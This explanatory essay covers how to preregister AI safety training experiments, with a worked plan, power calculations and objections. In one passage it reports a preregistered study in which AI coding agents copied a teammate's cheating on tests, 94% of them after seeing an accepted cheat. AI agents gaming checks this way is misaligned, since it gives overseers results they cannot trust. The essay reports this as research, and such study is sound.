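With language models, researchers can repeat a whole experiment hundreds of times, as Chen and colleagues' AI agents did in their search for safety training methods. Checking other people's results also takes less time and labor. The Open Science Collaboration needed 270 people and about three years to repeat 100 psychology studies, but an outside team could rerun many small safety training experiments in a few days if it had the code, data and prompts.

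## Can safety training experiments be preregistered, and what would the plan contain?

Researchers already preregister experiments with language models, including some that train them. But the registration date proves less than it does for a drug trial. When a company registers a trial before the first patient enrols, no results exist yet. A safety team usually has its models and test prompts before it writes a plan, so it could run the whole experiment in private, see that its method wins, and then register the plan without readers being able to tell.

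Even an honest team has usually seen some results before it thinks of preregistering. The team in the running example has by then trained 12 models and knows which one did best on its 50 prompts.

### Disclosing what came before

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want, such as the model version, the wording of prompts, the treatment of refusals and the rule for retrying failed answers. It covers experiments that use language models as participants, for example in economic games.

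To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to make 2,430 versions of one experiment. A score of 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on the version chosen. They could even pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present the agreement as a robustness check.

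The range overstates the problem somewhat, because part of it may reflect real differences between the nine models, which would be a finding, rather than analysis choices such as which rule to use for outliers.

Vaccaro's template for a plan requires exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the judge's instructions and the rules for excluding answers. Researchers who want to check several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. They must also confirm that data collection has not begun, and describe their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. Vaccaro acknowledges that a dishonest team can still lie. But the team would have to make a false statement on a public record, whereas now it can leave the failed attempts out of the paper.

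### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, found a way to ensure that researchers can't know the result when they register their plan. They develop their procedure on current models, register it along with rules for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't have tried the procedure on that model before registering, because it didn't exist yet.

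Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where the right answer is known. In one, a model labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were written by AI. In the other, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They ran 11 versions of each task on 20 models. They counted a result as manipulated if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. They also checked whether the same version produced a false effect on the next model.

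| Task | Manipulated results | False effect gone on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58% to 84% |

These figures mostly come from models that already existed. To test later models, Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March 2026. Seven versions had produced a false effect on the last model before that date, and six of them did not produce one on the first eligible model afterwards. With only seven cases, the Wilson interval for that proportion is 49% to 97%.

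The 73% for food diaries needs to be compared with how often any version reached the 53% threshold. In the published results, 24% of all valid combinations of model and version reached it, and 27% of the manipulated ones did so again on the next model. A version that had reached the threshold once was hardly more likely than any other to reach it again. This is what a fresh test should achieve, but it also suggests that many of the 44 cases were noise. Fair coin tosses would give 53 or more heads in 100 about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 results reached 59%, the level at which a one-sided test on 100 pairs becomes significant.

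Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one of the 11 versions. Someone who waited for a newer model without committing to a procedure could therefore have tried versions on it until one produced the desired result. The protection comes from the commitment, but about a quarter of the manipulated results survived even with it. The method doesn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built true differences into the diary data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

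### What carries over to training

Vaccaro and Thomas and colleagues studied measurements made with finished models, so their advice applies most directly to the judge in a safety paper, which is also a finished model that labels text. A team could commit to its judging instructions in advance and have the next eligible model score the answers. The team could not then have adjusted the instructions until that judge favoured its method, although a new judge may share the old one's biases.

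The equivalent for a training method would be to fix the recipe and apply it to the next suitable open model. Success would be impressive because it would also show that the method works on more than one model. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a learning rate that suits one model may not suit the next. The plan should therefore fix a tuning procedure instead of the final settings. Thomas and colleagues didn't test this approach, and their median wait of about ten days was for general-purpose models from four large companies. A team that needs an open model of a particular size might wait much longer.

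New training seeds are a weaker safeguard. The runs are supposed to happen after the team registers its plan, but the team can secretly do them beforehand, or do 20 and report only six. If a team works with an existing model, the surest way to keep the result unknown is to use test prompts the team has never had.

### Test prompts that someone else holds

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which developers submit models and NIST tests them on secret data, then publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme opened in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model. When NIST (2026) announced it, the three tasks were image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme can't yet be used to evaluate a safety training method.

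NIST also accepts datasets from outside groups, which might one day include sets of harmful requests, but the first phase has room for very few. NIST's *FAQs* warn that with so few tasks, results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new tasks. Even with secret prompts, a team could submit 12 models and report the best, so a plan would have to limit the number of submissions.

A colleague at another university, rather than a government programme, could choose the test prompts and withhold them until the team has posted a hash of each trained model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The hashes would show that the team finished training before it saw the prompts.

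### Preregistration in machine learning so far

The machine learning conference NeurIPS held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers of the first workshop objected that the field rewards researchers for beating the best score and that negative results go unpublished, so other groups waste time repeating the work. The workshops used registered reports, as some psychology journals do. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) also favoured registered reports for natural language processing.

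*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a lighter alternative to registered reports, which need reviewers willing to assess plans. Researchers fill in one form before training, covering the question, data, measures and baselines. They fill in another after tuning but before opening the test data, covering the final model, its hyperparameters and seeds, and any changes to the first form. This suits safety training because nobody knows the best learning rate in advance. The first form could also list the settings researchers will search, as *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests.

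Hofman and colleagues tried the preregistration forms on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to build a model that predicts depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do if the test score were disappointing, three of the six described going back to the test data, for example to try other hyperparameters, even though they had just completed a plan meant to prevent this. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the forms improve results, but it suggests that researchers need to understand why they should use a test set only once.

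*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is a more thorough example. It reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI coding agents copy a teammate's cheating. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and predicted a range for each result. Most groups had 84 agents, which Vaid chose using power simulations with rates from earlier experiments. Vaid corrected for multiple comparisons with Holm's method and dated every change to a plan.

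The series also shows that researchers can correct mistakes between preregistered experiments. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that the automatic detector flagged turned out to be cheating. Vaid revised the detector, and the figure was at least 99.4% in the next six experiments. Vaid planned a pooled analysis only after the experiments, and treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory.

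The main effect was large enough that few readers would suspect selective analysis. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. But Vaid stored the plans in the project's own repository and will release them with the published article, so outsiders can't compare them with the paper until then. Dates in a repository that its owner controls are also weaker evidence than dates from an independent registry.

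Vaid's agents were already trained, but other researchers have preregistered training runs. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether their audit could detect that a model had trained on test questions. They fixed the analysis before training small models on four kinds of data, with ten seeds for each kind. They counted each trained model, not each question, as one observation.

| Model | Extra advantage on exposed wording | 95% interval | Standard deviation between runs |
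|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (registered) | 4.3 points | −1.8 to 10.4 | 6.1 points |
| SmolLM2-360M (replication) | 2.0 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | 1.6 points |

The researchers report that the test on their registered model was underpowered, and that the evidence comes from one of two model families. Ten seeds were too few because the registered model's runs varied so much. Without a plan, they could have emphasized the second model's result and blamed noise for the first model's.

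Registered thresholds also make it harder to present a small gain as a success. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) required trained models to improve by at least 15 points on held-out problems. Qwen3-8B improved by 2 to 9 points, and the paper reports that it missed the threshold.

Plans also need a policy for changes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) studies how the effort needed to correct a fault grows with model size. For sycophancy, the estimated exponent was 0.89, or 0.83 with two extra seeds for the largest model. Canale reports both estimates and classes the result as undetermined under either one.

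*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only", and the researchers applied it to their own study. This is admirable, but if a trivial change carries the same penalty as a serious one, some teams will be tempted not to record it. Reporting the registered analysis next to the changed one gives readers more information.

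### A plan for the running example

The team in the running example can treat everything it has done so far as a pilot. Its plan might fit on one page:

| Item | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | The safety term makes answers to harmful requests safer and costs less than 5 points of helpfulness. |
| Pilot history | We trained 12 configurations once each and scored them all on the same 50 prompts. The best won 31 comparisons. |
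| Baseline | The same training with the safety term switched off, which the pilot lacked. |
| Tuning budget | 12 configurations per method. The new method uses the 12 from the pilot. The baseline gets three learning rates with four training lengths each. We score all 24 against the pilot baseline's answers on the original 50 prompts and keep the best of each method. |
| Final training | Six new seeds per method, listed here, which make six pairs of models. We use the last checkpoint, and every finished run counts. |
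| Primary outcome | The new method's average win rate over the six pairs, on 400 fresh harmful prompts. |
| Helpfulness | The change in the share of helpful answers to 1,000 fresh harmless prompts. A refusal counts as unhelpful. The margin is 5 points. |
| Test prompts | A colleague outside the team chooses them, and releases them after we post hashes of all 12 final models. |
| Judge | One dated model version with the attached instructions. It sees unnamed answers in random order and can't declare a tie. |
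| Human check | Two people label 100 random comparisons without knowing which model wrote which answer. We report how often they agree with the judge, separately for each method. |
| Broken answers | One retry, after which the answer counts against the model that gave it. |
| Decision rule | We claim an improvement if the whole 95% interval for the win rate is above 50%. We claim that helpfulness held up if the whole interval for the change is above −5 points. The full claim needs both. |
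| Exploratory | The best strength of the safety term, results by type of harm, other benchmarks and other judges. |
| Changes | We date and explain each one, and still report the registered analysis. |

The plan limits what the team can say after a mixed result. If only the win rate passes, the team can call the model safer but must add that the helpfulness test didn't rule out a loss of 5 points or more. If the win rate fails, the team reports that it didn't demonstrate an improvement, however good the exploratory results look.

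The sample sizes come from a power calculation. The team wants to detect a true win rate of 60%, the smallest gain it would find useful, and doesn't rely on the 62% from the pilot, which is probably inflated. It assumes that the effect of training varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. In squared percentage points, the variance of the average win rate is at most about:

2 × 3²/6 + 2,500/400 = 3 + 6.25 = 9.25

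The first term is for the six pairs of training runs. In the second term, 2,500 is the variance of a single win-or-loss verdict when the odds are even. The standard error is the square root of 9.25, or 3.0 points, so a 10-point gain is 3.3 standard errors. After an allowance for estimating the variation between runs from only six pairs, the power is about 89%, and a win rate of roughly 56% would pass. With three pairs, the power would be about 70%.

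For helpfulness, the team assumes that both methods give helpful answers 80% of the time, that the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, and that training runs vary by 1.5 points:

2 × 1.5²/6 + 1,600/1,000 = 0.75 + 1.6 = 2.35

The helpfulness test has a standard error of 1.5 points, and its power is again about 89% if the methods are equally helpful. If the two tests are independent, both succeed about 80% of the time. But if the safety term lowers helpfulness by one point, the power of the helpfulness test falls to about 72%. The team would have to decide beforehand whether to use more prompts or accept the lower power.

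Canale similarly recommends that a safety target include a maximum for over-refusal and another for lost capability, so that a model can't succeed by refusing everything. Canale's own experiments limited the loss of general knowledge but set no limit on over-refusal because the models only chose between two given answers.

### Objections

An obvious objection is that the plan takes too much compute. It requires 24 more training runs, 12 to tune the baseline and 12 for the final comparison, and the final models have to produce 16,800 answers. The largest model in the SHARD experiments took 19.4 GPU-hours to train, so 24 such runs would take about 466 GPU-hours. Many university groups could manage that, but it is a large increase for a team that had planned to stop at 12 runs. Nearly all of the extra compute goes to equal tuning and repeated seeds, which the team would need for a convincing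 result even without a registered plan.

A company training a very large model may be able to afford only one final run. It can still preregister the test of that model, as long as its claim is about the model and not the training method.

Researchers also worry that preregistration will slow them down, because a safety result can be out of date within months. A one-page plan takes little time to write, and the team has to make most of the decisions in it anyway. Waiting for a new model or for someone else to choose the prompts takes longer, so it makes sense to reserve those steps for a paper's main claim.

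A more serious worry is that plans will discourage exploration. Researchers often find interesting behaviour in models by accident, and a team can't register a hypothesis about something it hasn't noticed. Vaccaro replies that preregistration allows exploration but requires researchers to label it. A student in the trial by Hofman and colleagues had a similar worry about an earlier project on how transformer networks behave, then realised that the project was exploratory and wouldn't have needed a plan.

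A team can address much of this objection by registering only the final confirmatory run. It could try 100 methods without registering them, choose one, and write a plan for that method alone. On fresh prompts, a method with no effect would still have only about a 2.5% chance of passing the win-rate test.

Preregistration doesn't protect against a team that registers many plans and publishes only the successes. If the team registers a plan for each of 40 useless methods, one would be expected to pass by chance. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted flags near-duplicate plans and that OSF, another registry, makes plans public after an embargo. Readers could then look for plans that have no published paper, but this safeguard depends on someone checking.

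Another objection is that experiments with language models are so cheap to repeat that nobody needs a plan. Horton and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to try many versions and report only the one that worked, and that published code reproduces only that version. This is right about code, but a rerun by an independent group with new seeds and fresh prompts is still better evidence than the original team's plan. Plans therefore matter most for results that nobody else is likely to repeat, which probably include many of the expensive ones.

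Reviewers may also give authors no credit for preregistering. A registered test is more likely to produce a modest or negative result, and a paper with a 56% win rate and a wide interval may lose out to one that reports the best of 12 scores. Vaccaro wants conferences to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Registered reports would go further, but they depend on reviewers making time to assess plans. Until conferences change what they reward, a team's main incentive to preregister is that careful readers will trust its result more, which may not be enough for a student who needs a publication.
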